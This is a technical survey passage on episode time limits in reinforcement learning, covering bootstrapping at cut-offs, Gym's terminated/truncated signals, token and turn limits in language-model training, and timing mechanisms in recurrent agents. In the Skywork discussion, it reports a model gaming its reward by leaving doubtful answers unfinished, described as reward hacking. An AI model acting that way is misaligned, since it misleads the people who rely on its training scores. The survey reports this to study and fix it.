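The calculation is a rough guide to real tasks, where observations often contain some hint of the elapsed time and many episodes end before the limit.

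### Experiments with short training episodes

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO with and without the correction on Hopper and Walker2d, at $\gamma = 0.99$. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps, and test episodes could run for a million. They also trained standard PPO with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. The corrected agent did significantly better than standard PPO on both robots. They report that it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, even when training episodes lasted 200 steps.

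The million steps of hopping are stronger evidence than the scores. The long test runs were scored by discounted reward, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ everything after step 500 makes up less than 1% of an endless return, so the scores show that the corrected agent did better early in the run. Hopping for a million steps shows that its way of moving didn't depend on the episode ending soon.

The Infinite Cube Pusher is a task with no natural end. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target. When the cube touches the target, the agent earns 1 and the target jumps to a new random place. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, enough to reach one target in most cases. In tests of 1,000 steps, the corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one. In the table's example, the standard learner loses two thirds of the value at this training limit. In the cube task, most of the lost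 value comes from later targets, which are also the agent's reason to finish each push in a good position for the next.

The last experiment by Pardo and colleagues concerns experience replay, in which the learner keeps past steps in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had reported in 2017 that a badly sized buffer can seriously harm learning. One of their examples, which Pardo and colleagues call the Difficult Gridworld, is a maze with a fixed start and goal, a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result over 30 random seeds, finding that tabular Q-learning got worse very quickly as the buffer grew. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, Q-learning learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

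Penalties reverse the direction of the error. If each step gives a reward of −1 and time runs out 40 moves from the goal, the true value is about −40, but a learner that treats the cut-off as a real end records −1, as if timing out avoided the remaining penalties. Early in training, the agent wanders and runs out of time in many different cells. A large replay buffer keeps supplying those false endings long after the agent has learned to avoid them.

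Partial-episode bootstrapping depends on a usable estimate of the rewards that would follow the cut-off. If every episode begins in the same place and stops soon after, the agent may never visit the states that matter later, so Pardo and colleagues recommend randomizing the starting states. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested bootstrapping at a different kind of cut-off, where PPO stops every 128 steps to update its policy. Bootstrapping there, rather than waiting for full episodes, was essential on HalfCheetah, a running task, and helped on Acrobot, a swinging task, but seemed to hurt on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task.

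### When the correction makes no difference

A much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), found that the treatment of episodes cut off by the step limit did not seem to affect performance. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, including Hopper and Walker2d, to find out which design choices matter. In these "abandoned" episodes, the learner either treated the last step as a real end or set that step's advantage to zero and used the current value estimate as the target. The second option is close to partial-episode bootstrapping, except that the last reward has no effect on the update. They attributed the lack of effect on performance to the limit of 1,000 steps and advised that long limits need no special treatment.

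The worked example supports that explanation. At 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias is 9%, compared with 25% at the 300 steps Pardo and colleagues used for Hopper and 66% at the 50 steps of the cube task. Many of the agents probably didn't reach the limit, since they trained for only one or two million steps. In another experiment from the study, 95% of the configurations scored no more than about 565 on Walker2d, averaged over training. The robot earns roughly 1 per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed, so its typical episode must have ended well before step 1,000.

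The two studies also measured different things. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored agents by their undiscounted return within ordinary episodes, so a fall at step 1,001 would not have lowered the score. Pardo and colleagues let the robots continue past the cut-off. The findings don't conflict, and neither study tested the other's claim.

A third result suggests that a limit of 1,000 steps can sometimes be harmful. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, with a limit of 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps at 50 steps per second. Bootstrapping at the limit made the value estimates more accurate and raised the total reward by about 10 to 20%. The limit may matter here partly because a walking robot that has learned not to fall reaches it in nearly every episode,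 but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to be sure.

Practitioners have tended to agree with Andrychowicz and colleagues. In the GitHub discussion *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, one contributor said that, as they understood it, handling limits properly usually makes little difference to performance. The discussion also mentions a practical drawback, a doubling of the observation size.

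### From "done" to "terminated" and "truncated"

OpenAI Gym's single "done" signal made the mistake easy to make, because a separate field that many programmers didn't know about gave the reason an episode ended. Rudin and colleagues looked through several PPO implementations and concluded that they often avoided the problem by assuming that an environment never times out, or does so only on the last step of a batch. Rudin's team couldn't assume this because their batches had only a few dozen steps per robot and their episodes had 1,000, so they changed the Gym interface.

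In 2022, Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* for Gym called a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations incorrect because they take "done" to mean termination. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes a small check from July of that year, in which the developers looked at the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (a DQN, or deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network). Only the TensorFlow Agents tutorial handled time limits correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed its own interface, which returns a discount factor in place of "done".

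From version 0.26, Gym returned two separate signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and its successor Gymnasium kept them. The developers preferred a change that made old programs fail, so that their owners would have to look at the code. They considered gentler changes, such as a "done" value that carried more information, but rejected them because old programs would have kept running and silently ignored the new information. They rejected Google's design for a similar reason, and also because they wanted environments to be free of assumptions about the learning method.

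A program can still make the new interface behave like the old one. Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* offers a "simple migration" in which "done" is true if either signal is true, and says this works for many cases. The merged signal is fine for deciding when to reset, but a program that also uses it to decide whether to bootstrap has the same fault that the change was meant to remove. The guide also gives a better version.

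The convention has spread to newer libraries. *Jaxnasium* (2026) returns both signals and keeps the last observation of each episode for bootstrapping, and it notes that recent versions of Gymnax, an earlier library, also separate the two. But the change isn't complete. According to PyTorch's documentation, one of its wrappers for robot tasks sets "terminated" equal to "done" and gives no signal for time limits, so users have to count the steps themselves.

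### Keeping the right last observation

Correct flags don't help if the learner evaluates the wrong state. This can happen because training programs usually run many copies of an environment in parallel and reset each copy as soon as its episode ends, so the observation stored after the cut-off may be the first of the next episode.

*Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) explains the two ways Gymnasium can reset an environment automatically. By default, the environment returns the true last observation and resets on the next step, ignoring the agent's action. That step joins two unrelated episodes, so the learner has to leave it out. The other way is to reset within the same step. The environment then returns the new episode's first observation, and the program has to fetch the old episode's last one from a separate field, "final_obs". Either way, each entry in a replay buffer should hold the observation,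 the action, the reward, the "terminated" flag and the true next observation. A one-step learner doesn't need to store the "truncated" flag.

Code written for one arrangement goes wrong under the other, often without an error message. The table lists the common mistakes and the symptoms that follow from the update rules.

| Mistake | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Using "done" to decide whether to bootstrap | Values too low with rewards and too high with penalties; worse as the agent survives longer |
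| Bootstrapping at every ending, real ones included | Failure looks cheap, because the learner credits a fallen robot with future reward |
| Bootstrapping from the next episode's first observation | Values near the cut-off drift towards the value of a starting state |
| Letting the GAE sum run on past an ending | The last actions of one episode get credit or blame for the next |
| Training on the step that only performs a reset | The agent learns from an action that the environment ignored |

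The third mistake is the hardest to notice on a task like pole-balancing, where the first and last observations of an episode have about the same value. In a maze it can be severe, because the agent may be next to the goal when time runs out and far from it after the reset.

Many programs rescale observations before passing them to the network, which can introduce a further error. In Gymnasium 1.1, several of the add-ons that do this didn't support resets within the same step, because they would have missed the observation in "final_obs". The network would then have had to evaluate the last state from numbers on a different scale. Gym versions before 0.22 did not return final observations at all, according to PyTorch, whose library fills the gap with a marker for missing data.

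### Longer episodes and random resets

Another way to deal with the cut-off is to move it further away. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* needs accurate returns to train a value network from scratch, at a point when there is no trustworthy estimate to bootstrap from. It therefore runs each episode past its nominal limit $T$, up to

$$T^{\text{ext}} = T + \frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln \gamma},$$

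where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ the largest acceptable error in the return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, or 1% of the largest possible return, this comes to 459 extra steps. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the same 1% takes about 4,600. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, pretraining with the extension needed 10.4% fewer environment steps in total than pretraining without it. The method costs extra simulation in every episode, and it can't help if the robot physically has to stop.

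*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) compared resets at fixed intervals with resets that had the same small probability at every step. The first task was a grid of 120 by 120 cells with the goal 40 moves from the start. Both kinds of reset sped up learning, partly because they cut short long, aimless wandering. Fixed intervals gave the larger gain at their best setting, but performance fell steeply if the interval was too short. Random resets were less sensitive to the setting. On a grid half as wide, resets slowed learning.

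Zhou and colleagues made no value update across a reset, so the resets changed which states the agent visited but not the best policy. They contrast this with lowering the discount factor, which made a longer and safer route optimal in a second grid task where wind can blow the agent off a cliff. If the learner had recorded each random reset as a termination, a reset probability of $p$ would have had the same effect as multiplying $\gamma$ by $1-p$, and the agent could have learned a different route.

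The benefit of random resets depends on how hard the reward is to find. In a third task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Random resets helped a DQN when the valley was extra deep and the only reward was at the top. They made no difference in the standard valley, or when a penalty on every step already gave the DQN something to learn from.

When thousands of simulations run in parallel, resetting them all at the same time can also harm learning. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if every copy starts at step 0 and the learner updates its policy every 25 steps, for example, the first batch contains only steps 0 to 24, the second only steps 25 to 49, and so on. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the learner goes through 39 more updates before it sees the start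 of an episode again, and by then it may have forgotten what it learned there. They instead start the copies at different points in the episode, so that every batch covers all of it. In a toy task with a fixed batch length, PPO with simultaneous resets performed worse as episodes grew longer, but PPO with staggered resets did not. They also report faster learning and better final policies on simulated robots. Bootstrapping correctly at the cut-off would not solve this problem, because each target can be right even when the batch covers only one part of the episode.

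## Token and turn limits in the training of language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as solving competition mathematics questions or fixing software bugs. An episode is one attempt at a problem. The actions are tokens, the word fragments that make up the model's text, and the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

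Attempts vary greatly in length, so developers limit tokens and, for agents that use tools, often turns or seconds as well. A response that hits the limit stops before it gives an answer. This is a real failure if users will run the model under the same limit. But developers often set a short limit only to save computing time and plan to allow longer responses later. The cut-off is then a truncation, and a score of 0 may penalize sound reasoning.

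### Training without a value function

With a learned value function, a trainer can still use a form of bootstrapping at the cut-off. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a version of PPO that generates at most 8,000 tokens per training step, although a full response may run to 24,000. It updates the policy on the unfinished text and continues the response in the next step. The method sets the value of the next state equal to that of the last one, because one more token rarely changes the expected reward much. With no discounting and no reward yet, the one-step error at the cut-off is therefore zero. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the trained model scored 62 points, and the method matched ordinary PPO in 60% less time. A response with no answer after 24,000 tokens still scores 0, so the method corrects only the intermediate cut-offs.

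Many developers instead use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value function. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. The group mean estimates how well the model does on the question as a whole, but it can't show how promising a particular half-finished response is. Partial-episode bootstrapping needs exactly that estimate, so it is not directly available.

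### One group of eight

Suppose the model writes eight responses, of which three are correct, two are wrong and three hit the limit. The trainer can score the truncated responses as failures. It can mask them, so they still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation but their tokens don't contribute to the update. Or it can drop them and compute the statistics from the other five. Trainers routinely mask text the model didn't write, such as tool results, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains.

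| Treatment of truncated responses | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Incentive to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0.60 |
| Mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | no update | 0.225 |
| Drop | +0.82 | −1.22 | no update | 0 |

The last column comes from a decomposition in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). Accuracy under a limit is $pq$, where $p$ is the probability that a response finishes and $q$ is the accuracy of the finished ones. Here $p = 5/8$ and $q = 3/5$. Leaving a truncated response out of the update has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline $b$, so training raises

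$$pq + (1-p)\,b,$$

with $b$ held fixed. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the gain from a small increase in $p$ is $q - b$. Scoring truncated responses as failures corresponds to $b = 0$, which gives the full incentive $q$. With masking, $b$ is the mean of the whole group, $pq$, and the incentive shrinks to $q(1-p)$. With dropping, $b = q$ and no incentive to finish remains.

### Masking in mathematics training

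*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, introduced masking under the name "overlong filtering". Training a 32-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO gave a score of 30 points on AIME 2024, and adding the filtering raised it to 36.

The Skywork report compares all three treatments on a model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 40% of responses. When truncated responses counted as failures, the model quickly learned to finish more often, although the accuracy of its finished responses fell sharply at first. When the trainer dropped truncated responses, the finished ones became more accurate, but truncation kept rising and overall accuracy fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking. One possible reason is that the trainer penalizes wrong answers heavily and unfinished ones not at all, so the model can raise $q$ by leaving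 doubtful attempts unfinished. Masking gave results in between, which matches the order in the table.

With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, all three versions were about equally accurate. Scoring truncated responses as failures also shortened the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, and later training with longer limits still improved the model. The Skywork developers therefore used no mask.

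*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a clear benefit from masking at the same 8,000-token limit, which about 30% of responses exceeded at first. The benefit shrank at 16,000 tokens and disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, scoring truncated responses as failures worked better, with 71.4 points against 70.2 on AIME 2024 and 48.0 against 45.1 on a coding benchmark. The AIME gap is small compared with the standard deviation of a single AIME score, which was about 0.7. The disagreement with Skywork at 8,000 tokens remains unexplained, though the two teams started from different models.

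*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, also found that masking helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens and did little at 20,000. The content of the truncated responses helps to explain the difference. The shorter limit cut off many responses in the middle of normal reasoning, while those that reached the longer one were more often stuck in repetition. The study also found a drawback to penalizing truncated responses, although this difference seems to favour doing so at long limits. Among overlong responses from instruction-tuned models, the share consisting of endless repetition grew without a mask but fell and stayed low with one. The study suggests that penalizing unfinished text interferes with learning when to stop.

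A trainer can also mask only some truncated responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on coding models, masks a set proportion of them but never those whose last 128 tokens repeat the previous 128. Masking more responses made outputs lengthen faster and performance peak earlier, but at a lower level.

### Penalizing length gradually

Under a hard limit, going a few tokens over can sharply lower a response's reward. DAPO makes this change gradual with a penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 20,480, where generation stops. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1 before the penalty, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. Adding the penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41, but the training already used filtering and one other technique, so this gain doesn't show what the penalty would do alone.

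*DLER* (2025) treats a hard token limit as the simplest length penalty for developers who want short answers. Tightening the limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the average variance of rewards within a group from 0.29 to 0.4. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation when it computes advantages, so the higher variance biases them. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch reduced this bias.

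The same division can magnify a mild penalty. If all eight responses in a group are correct, their rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. But if one of them is slightly too long and scores 0.99, its advantage becomes −2.65, a larger penalty than a wrong answer received in the earlier example. In a group of eight wrong answers, a length penalty gives the shortest ones a positive advantage, so the model learns to give short wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties under GRPO frequently lead to "reward collapse", a sudden drop in both length and accuracy.

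*FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent whose trainer penalizes length only in completed, successful runs. The trainer discards a group if all its runs had the same outcome before the penalty was applied. The penalty kept runs from growing ever longer and did not noticeably lower performance.

### Turn and clock limits for agents

A coding agent alternates between writing text and running commands, so it can run out of turns as well as tokens. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair faults in scientific simulation code, with limits of 50 turns and 65,536 response tokens. They compared a run that scored truncated episodes as failures with one that masked them.

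| | Failures, first step | Failures, last step | Masked, first step | Masked, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.339 | 0.078 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Truncated episodes | 29% | 39% | 29% | 2% |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 | 327 | 1,095 | 1,165 |
| Turns per episode | 34.9 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 24.1 |

Without the mask, reward climbed to 0.573 and then collapsed. Geng and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Truncated episodes contain the most tokens, and the update averages over tokens, so the penalty falls most heavily on long attempts. The model then writes less per turn, so it needs more turns, hits the turn limit more often and receives more penalties. With the mask, the model finished sooner because it completed repairs in fewer turns, while the length of each turn stayed about the same.

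Geng and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between repeated runs, and the two runs started at different reward levels. Still, a fall to 0.078 is hard to explain by the difference in starting reward. On separate test tasks from one simulator, masked training raised the mean reward from 0.357 to 0.857, with hints that gave the file, line and kind of fault.

Other agent developers have adopted similar masks. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) applies one to research agents that exceed a token or turn limit, and *Video-o3* (2026) does the same for a model that searches long videos. *SWE-Master* (2026), however, reports that masking made a software-repair agent's reward decline until training collapsed. This agent had already learned from many long demonstrations. Early in training, about 20% of its runs hit a limit, often because it kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting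 its work. Masking may have worked poorly for this agent because it weakens the incentive to finish.

About 24% of these truncated runs had fixed the fault. The SWE-Master trainer therefore grades the code as it stands when a run reaches its limit of 150 turns, 108,000 tokens of context or 5,400 seconds, and gives half the normal reward if the code works. After each turn, the agent also receives the number of turns remaining, a kind of time input that suits a limit that is part of the task. The trainer masks only runs that end because of failures in the computing system, which the agent's choices don't cause.

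FrogNano uses the same half reward. If one of the three truncated runs in the group of eight had solved its task, its advantage would rise from −0.77 to +0.13, while the other two would fall to −0.94. Grading the unfinished work measures the state at the cut-off, whereas bootstrapping would estimate it. This grading works for software because a program can be correct before the agent declares it finished, but a half-written mathematical argument usually contains no answer to grade.

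### Stopping unproductive runs early

A well-chosen cut-off can also improve training. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that solve puzzles by asking questions over several turns. These agents sometimes lose track of what they have learned and start repeating themselves. Under PPO, the estimated value then falls turn after turn, and GAE carries these drops back to earlier actions. If the unproductive stretch is long enough, even a useful opening question can receive a negative advantage. The researchers measured such a negative drift in failed runs.

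Their method stops a run when several turns in a row bring no progress, as judged by signs such as repeated questions. This reduced the drift and, across five tasks, improved scores by up to 30 points and cut token use by up to 34%. Unlike a fixed limit, the rule lets a long run continue while it is making progress, but the developer needs a usable measure of progress for each task.

### Unfinished as a separate outcome

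Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, do not class unfinished answers as failures. In their example, one model gave three responses to the same mathematics question. One was correct after 1,478 tokens, one was wrong after 3,032, and one was unfinished at the limit of 4,096. Accuracy among the finished responses is 100% with a budget of 2,000 tokens but 50% with a budget of 3,500, although the responses are the same. This measure is therefore misleading unless we also know how many responses finished.

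The statistical model treats correct and wrong completion as two competing events, and an unfinished response as right-censored, like a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. Such a response is known to have needed more than 4,096 tokens, but not whether its answer would have been correct. Dropping it would discard the information about its length, and scoring it as a failure would add a wrong answer that the language model never gave.

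Jiang and colleagues used the method to choose a model and a token budget before generation, but did not test it as a training signal. Under hypothetical prices, it cut the average cost by 53% relative to a strong reference model, with 96.4% of questions answered correctly within the budget, compared with 97.3% for the reference.

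## How agents without a clock keep time

Some of the software-repair agents in the previous section received a count of their remaining turns. Most agents get no time input and have to keep time themselves, either through their own actions or through memory. In the studies below, the memory is a recurrent network, which carries information from each step to the next. Researchers have found agents using both methods, mostly in tasks taken from psychology that reward an agent for timing an interval.

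### Reproducing an interval

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) adapted a task that neuroscientists had used with people and monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen and moves its gaze in small steps. It first looks at a cross in the centre, and a target appears elsewhere. A red "Ready" cue flashes, and after a sample interval a yellow "Set" cue follows. The agent's gaze must then reach the target after the same length of time. The agent earns a reward if the two intervals match within a tolerance.

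The sample interval varied at random from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds at 60 frames per second. An agent can't succeed on all of these intervals by learning one fixed delay, so it has to measure each one before reproducing it.

The researchers compared two agents that processed the screen in the same way. One then passed the result through an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common recurrent network that can hold values over many steps. The other used an ordinary feedforward network, which has no memory. The recurrent agent became almost perfectly accurate. It also reproduced intervals that were not in its training, both between the ten trained durations and beyond them, so it had not just memorized those ten.

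To find out how the agent did this, Deverett and colleagues reduced the activity of the LSTM's 128 units to the single combination that varied most. This combined activity rose steadily from the Ready cue, whatever the length of the interval. At the Set cue it began to fall, and it took as long to return to its starting value as it had taken to rise. A longer sample interval lets the activity climb higher, so it takes longer to come down. The height at the Set cue therefore stores the duration, and the agent can use the return to the starting value as its signal to act for any duration. Neuroscientists have recorded very similar activity in the parietal cortex of monkeys doing this task.

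The agent could keep time even when its LSTM was untrained. In another version, the researchers set the LSTM's weights at random and kept them fixed while training the layers before and after it, and this agent learned the task as well as the original. This is likely because a random recurrent network passes through a series of different states after a cue, and the trained layers can learn which of these states should trigger an action.

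Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, had less success with frozen networks. Their frozen LSTM and their ordinary LSTM both failed to learn a timing task in a simulated three-dimensional maze, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of freezing the weights.

### The agent's gaze as a clock

The feedforward agent also learned to reproduce intervals, although more slowly and less accurately. It chose its action at each frame using only the current screen, so the information about time had to be on the screen. Deverett and colleagues found this information by plotting where the agent looked.

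After the Ready cue, the agent's gaze followed the same path in every trial. When the Set cue flashed, the gaze left this path and followed another to the target. The longer the sample interval, the further the gaze had travelled by the Set cue, and the longer it then took to reach the target. The recurrent agent instead kept its gaze near the centre until the Set cue and then moved it steadily towards the target.

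The researchers call this strategy "autostigmergy". Stigmergy is coordination in which individuals pass information to others by changing their surroundings. Here the agent uses its own earlier movements to inform its later choices, so erasing its memory would not stop it from keeping time. The researchers compare this with a study in which rats that had to time a particular interval developed a fixed routine of movements lasting about that long.

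The feedforward agent's errors resembled those of people and animals. It made the shortest intervals too long and the longest too short. It did worse than the recurrent agent on durations it hadn't been trained on. The spread of its responses grew with the duration $x$ roughly as $a + b\,x^{0.7}$. If we ignore the constant $a$, an interval ten times as long has about five times the spread. In people and animals, the spread is roughly proportional to the duration, a pattern known as scalar variability.

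The feedforward agent also needed long stretches of experience to learn its gaze path. It did much worse when Deverett and colleagues computed the learning signal over 10 steps at a time instead of 100. The recurrent agent did not, because its memory was still trained on the full 100 steps.

### Ramping units and time cells

Neuroscientists describe two kinds of brain cell whose activity follows time. Ramping cells become steadily more or less active during an interval. Each time cell is active at a particular moment, so a group of them fires in sequence. In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) looked for units of both kinds in recurrent agents and tested whether the agents used them to tell the time.

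In one study, researchers trained 50 agents on each of two tasks. In the first, a timing task, the agent saw two stimuli of different durations and had to choose the longer one. In the second, which only required the agent to remember what it saw, it was shown one of two stimuli and, after a delay, had to choose the other. Agents developed ramping units and time cells in both tasks, but ramping units were more common in the timing task.

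In the second task, an agent doesn't need to time the delay to choose an action, but it does need to time it to learn accurate values. Because of discounting, an accurate value estimate rises as the reward gets closer. The agent's input stays the same during the delay, so the estimate can rise only if something in the network changes with time.

To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained agents with separate recurrent networks for values and policy. Many failed to learn, but those that succeeded developed ramping units and ordinary time cells in the value network. The units in the policy network oscillated, and almost none ramped. An agent may therefore track time because its training method uses value estimates, even if its task doesn't reward timing.

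Such units are weak evidence that an agent uses time to choose its actions. By the usual statistical test, almost every unit in the untrained networks counted as a time cell, although none counted as a ramping cell. In trained networks, Lin and colleagues found that disabling time cells or ramping cells hurt performance no more than disabling the same number of units at random. They also tried hiding units from the output layers while leaving the rest of the network running normally. They had to hide many more units than they had to disable before performance fell, which suggests that these units matter mainly through their influence on the rest of the network.

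A simple linear model could estimate the elapsed time from the activity of the network's units just as well when the agent chose the wrong stimulus as when it chose the right one. Since the network still contained information about elapsed time in the trials the agent got wrong, the errors must have arisen in how the agent stored, compared or used the durations.

Apparent time cells can track the agent's location instead of time. When Lin and colleagues let the agent move around an arena during the delay, they again found units that seemed to respond to particular moments. But scrambling the agent's location in the data significantly reduced the information that these units carried, while scrambling the time labels did not.

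### Oscillations and rotating states

A network can also keep time by oscillating. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) gave an LSTM agent one video frame per step and rewarded it for marking every fourth frame. The agent lost a point for marking a wrong frame or missing a right one. Most of the network's units came to oscillate with a period of four steps, and those with the most influence on the marking action oscillated most strongly. Agents that had to mark every second, third or fifth frame developed oscillations with matching periods.

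In another version, the agent had to begin marking when a red frame appeared at an unpredictable time. The same units oscillated weakly and at other frequencies before the frame appeared, then strongly and at about the required rate afterward.

Once trained, the agent still earned the maximum of 5 points per episode when blank frames replaced the video, and 4.35 when random frames did. But agents trained from the start on blank, constant or random frames failed to learn, so Pednekar and colleagues conclude that the agent needs a coherent visual sequence to develop its rhythm. This can't be true of recurrent agents in general, since Lin's agents learned to track time through delays with no input. Pednekar's training runs were all the same length, so the agents without a normal video may have needed more training.

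*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* offers a mathematical account of how ramping units, time cells and oscillations can have a common origin. In this 2025 study, Lu, Zhang and colleagues used a state-space model, a type of recurrent network whose memory changes by a simple linear rule. When there is no input, each unit follows

$$h_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,h_i(t), \qquad |\lambda_i| = 1,$$

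where $h_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are complex numbers, which we can picture as arrows on a plane. Each step turns the arrow $h_i$ by a fixed angle without changing its length. The unit's visible activity is the arrow's horizontal position.

Suppose an arrow of length 1 turns 6 degrees per step over a 30-step delay, completing half a circle. Its activity then depends on the angle at which it starts.

| Starting angle | Activity at step 0 | At step 15 | At step 30 | Resembles |
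|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 | a unit that ramps down |
| −90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | a time cell |
| −180° | −1 | 0 | 1 | a unit that ramps up |

An arrow that turns much faster goes round several times during the delay and looks like an oscillation.

Lu and colleagues trained this network to identify the longest of three stimuli, and ten agents averaged 88.1% accuracy. During the two delays between the stimuli, 21.0% of the units counted as time cells and 61.8% as ramping cells. A unit can belong to both groups.

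Much of this structure existed before training. Lu and colleagues set the initial rotation speeds with a method called HiPPO, which makes the network's state a compressed summary of its past input. These speeds hardly changed as the agent learned. When the researchers trained only the output layers, accuracy reached 50.4%. A network with random initial speeds reached 34.1%, close to the one in three expected from guessing.

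After full training, however, the randomly initialized network was about as accurate as the other, and its units showed no visible order in time. An agent can therefore judge durations well without recognizable time cells, so an observer who looked only for time cells would miss its timekeeping.

The ordered network handled longer delays better. Lu and colleagues tested agents trained with 30-step delays on delays of up to 200 steps. At 100 steps, the states kept rotating and the units' peaks covered the whole delay, though in a different order. Accuracy fell at first, but retraining the output layers partly restored it. The randomly initialized network did not recover this way.

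### Memory that works at many time scales

An LSTM agent usually takes longer to learn to time a long interval than a short one. Kabir and colleagues built a memory intended to make learning about equally fast at every timescale. It has two layers, with weights that come from formulas and stay fixed during training.

The first layer contains traces that fade at different rates. A trace with decay rate $s$ follows

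$$F_s(t) = e^{-s}\,F_s(t-1) + f(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the input. After a single pulse, the trace shrinks as $e^{-st}$, so its size shows how long ago the pulse occurred. A trace that fades quickly measures short times well but soon disappears, and one that fades slowly barely changes at first. Many rates together cover a wide range of times.

The second layer combines traces with similar rates into units that each peak at a certain time after the pulse. The width of a unit's response is proportional to its peak time, so if a unit that peaks at step 30 has a width of 10 steps, one that peaks at step 300 has a width of 100.

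The peak times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. One of the agents had eight units covering 1 to 1,000 steps, so each unit peaked about 2.7 times as late as the one before. If every interval in a task becomes 2.7 times as long, the pattern of activity shifts by one unit but keeps its shape, so the learning problem is about as hard as before.

The design is based on findings about the brain. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) describes "temporal context cells", whose activity fades exponentially at many different rates. It reports that time cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, also appear to be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

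Kabir and colleagues tested the memory on tasks with different time scales, such as telling short intervals from long ones when the intervals ranged from 30 to 48 steps or from 300 to 480. Their agents learned at a similar speed at each scale, while the learning speed of LSTM agents varied. With extra layers that ignore where along the row of units a pattern appears, an agent trained at one scale also performed perfectly, without further training, when everything in its environment took two or four times as long.

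Ignoring the time scale could be a disadvantage when the time limit is fixed, because layers that do this also discard the number of steps that have passed. Even without those layers, a unit whose response peaks near step 1,000 responds over hundreds of steps. So an action that is rewarded only on the last step would probably be hard to learn, as with the scaled time input.

### Chronocooked

The studies so far used different tasks, rewards and networks, so they are difficult to compare. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez et al., 2026), a later project from the same group as the video study, provides a shared set of timing tasks in a small simulated kitchen. The agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for the soup to cook and delivers it. The oven has a timer that the agent can't see. An episode ends when the agent delivers the soup or after 200 steps.

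The researchers compared a CNN (convolutional neural network), which has no memory, with an LSTM and a CTRNN (continuous-time recurrent neural network), which is closer to models of biological neurons. The recurrent networks had 8, 125 or 256 memory units.

In the first task, the soup is ready after a fixed number of steps, but the oven doesn't show when it is ready. Trying to take the soup early has no effect and carries no penalty, so an agent can get the maximum score either by trying at every step or by learning the cooking time and waiting. To distinguish these strategies, Pednekar and colleagues measured the "first oven check", the time on the oven's timer when the agent begins the unbroken series of attempts that ends with it getting the soup. The table shows the average first oven check for three cooking times.

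| Agent | 4 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 2.0 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| LSTM, 256 units | 4.0 | 12.0 | 23.7 |

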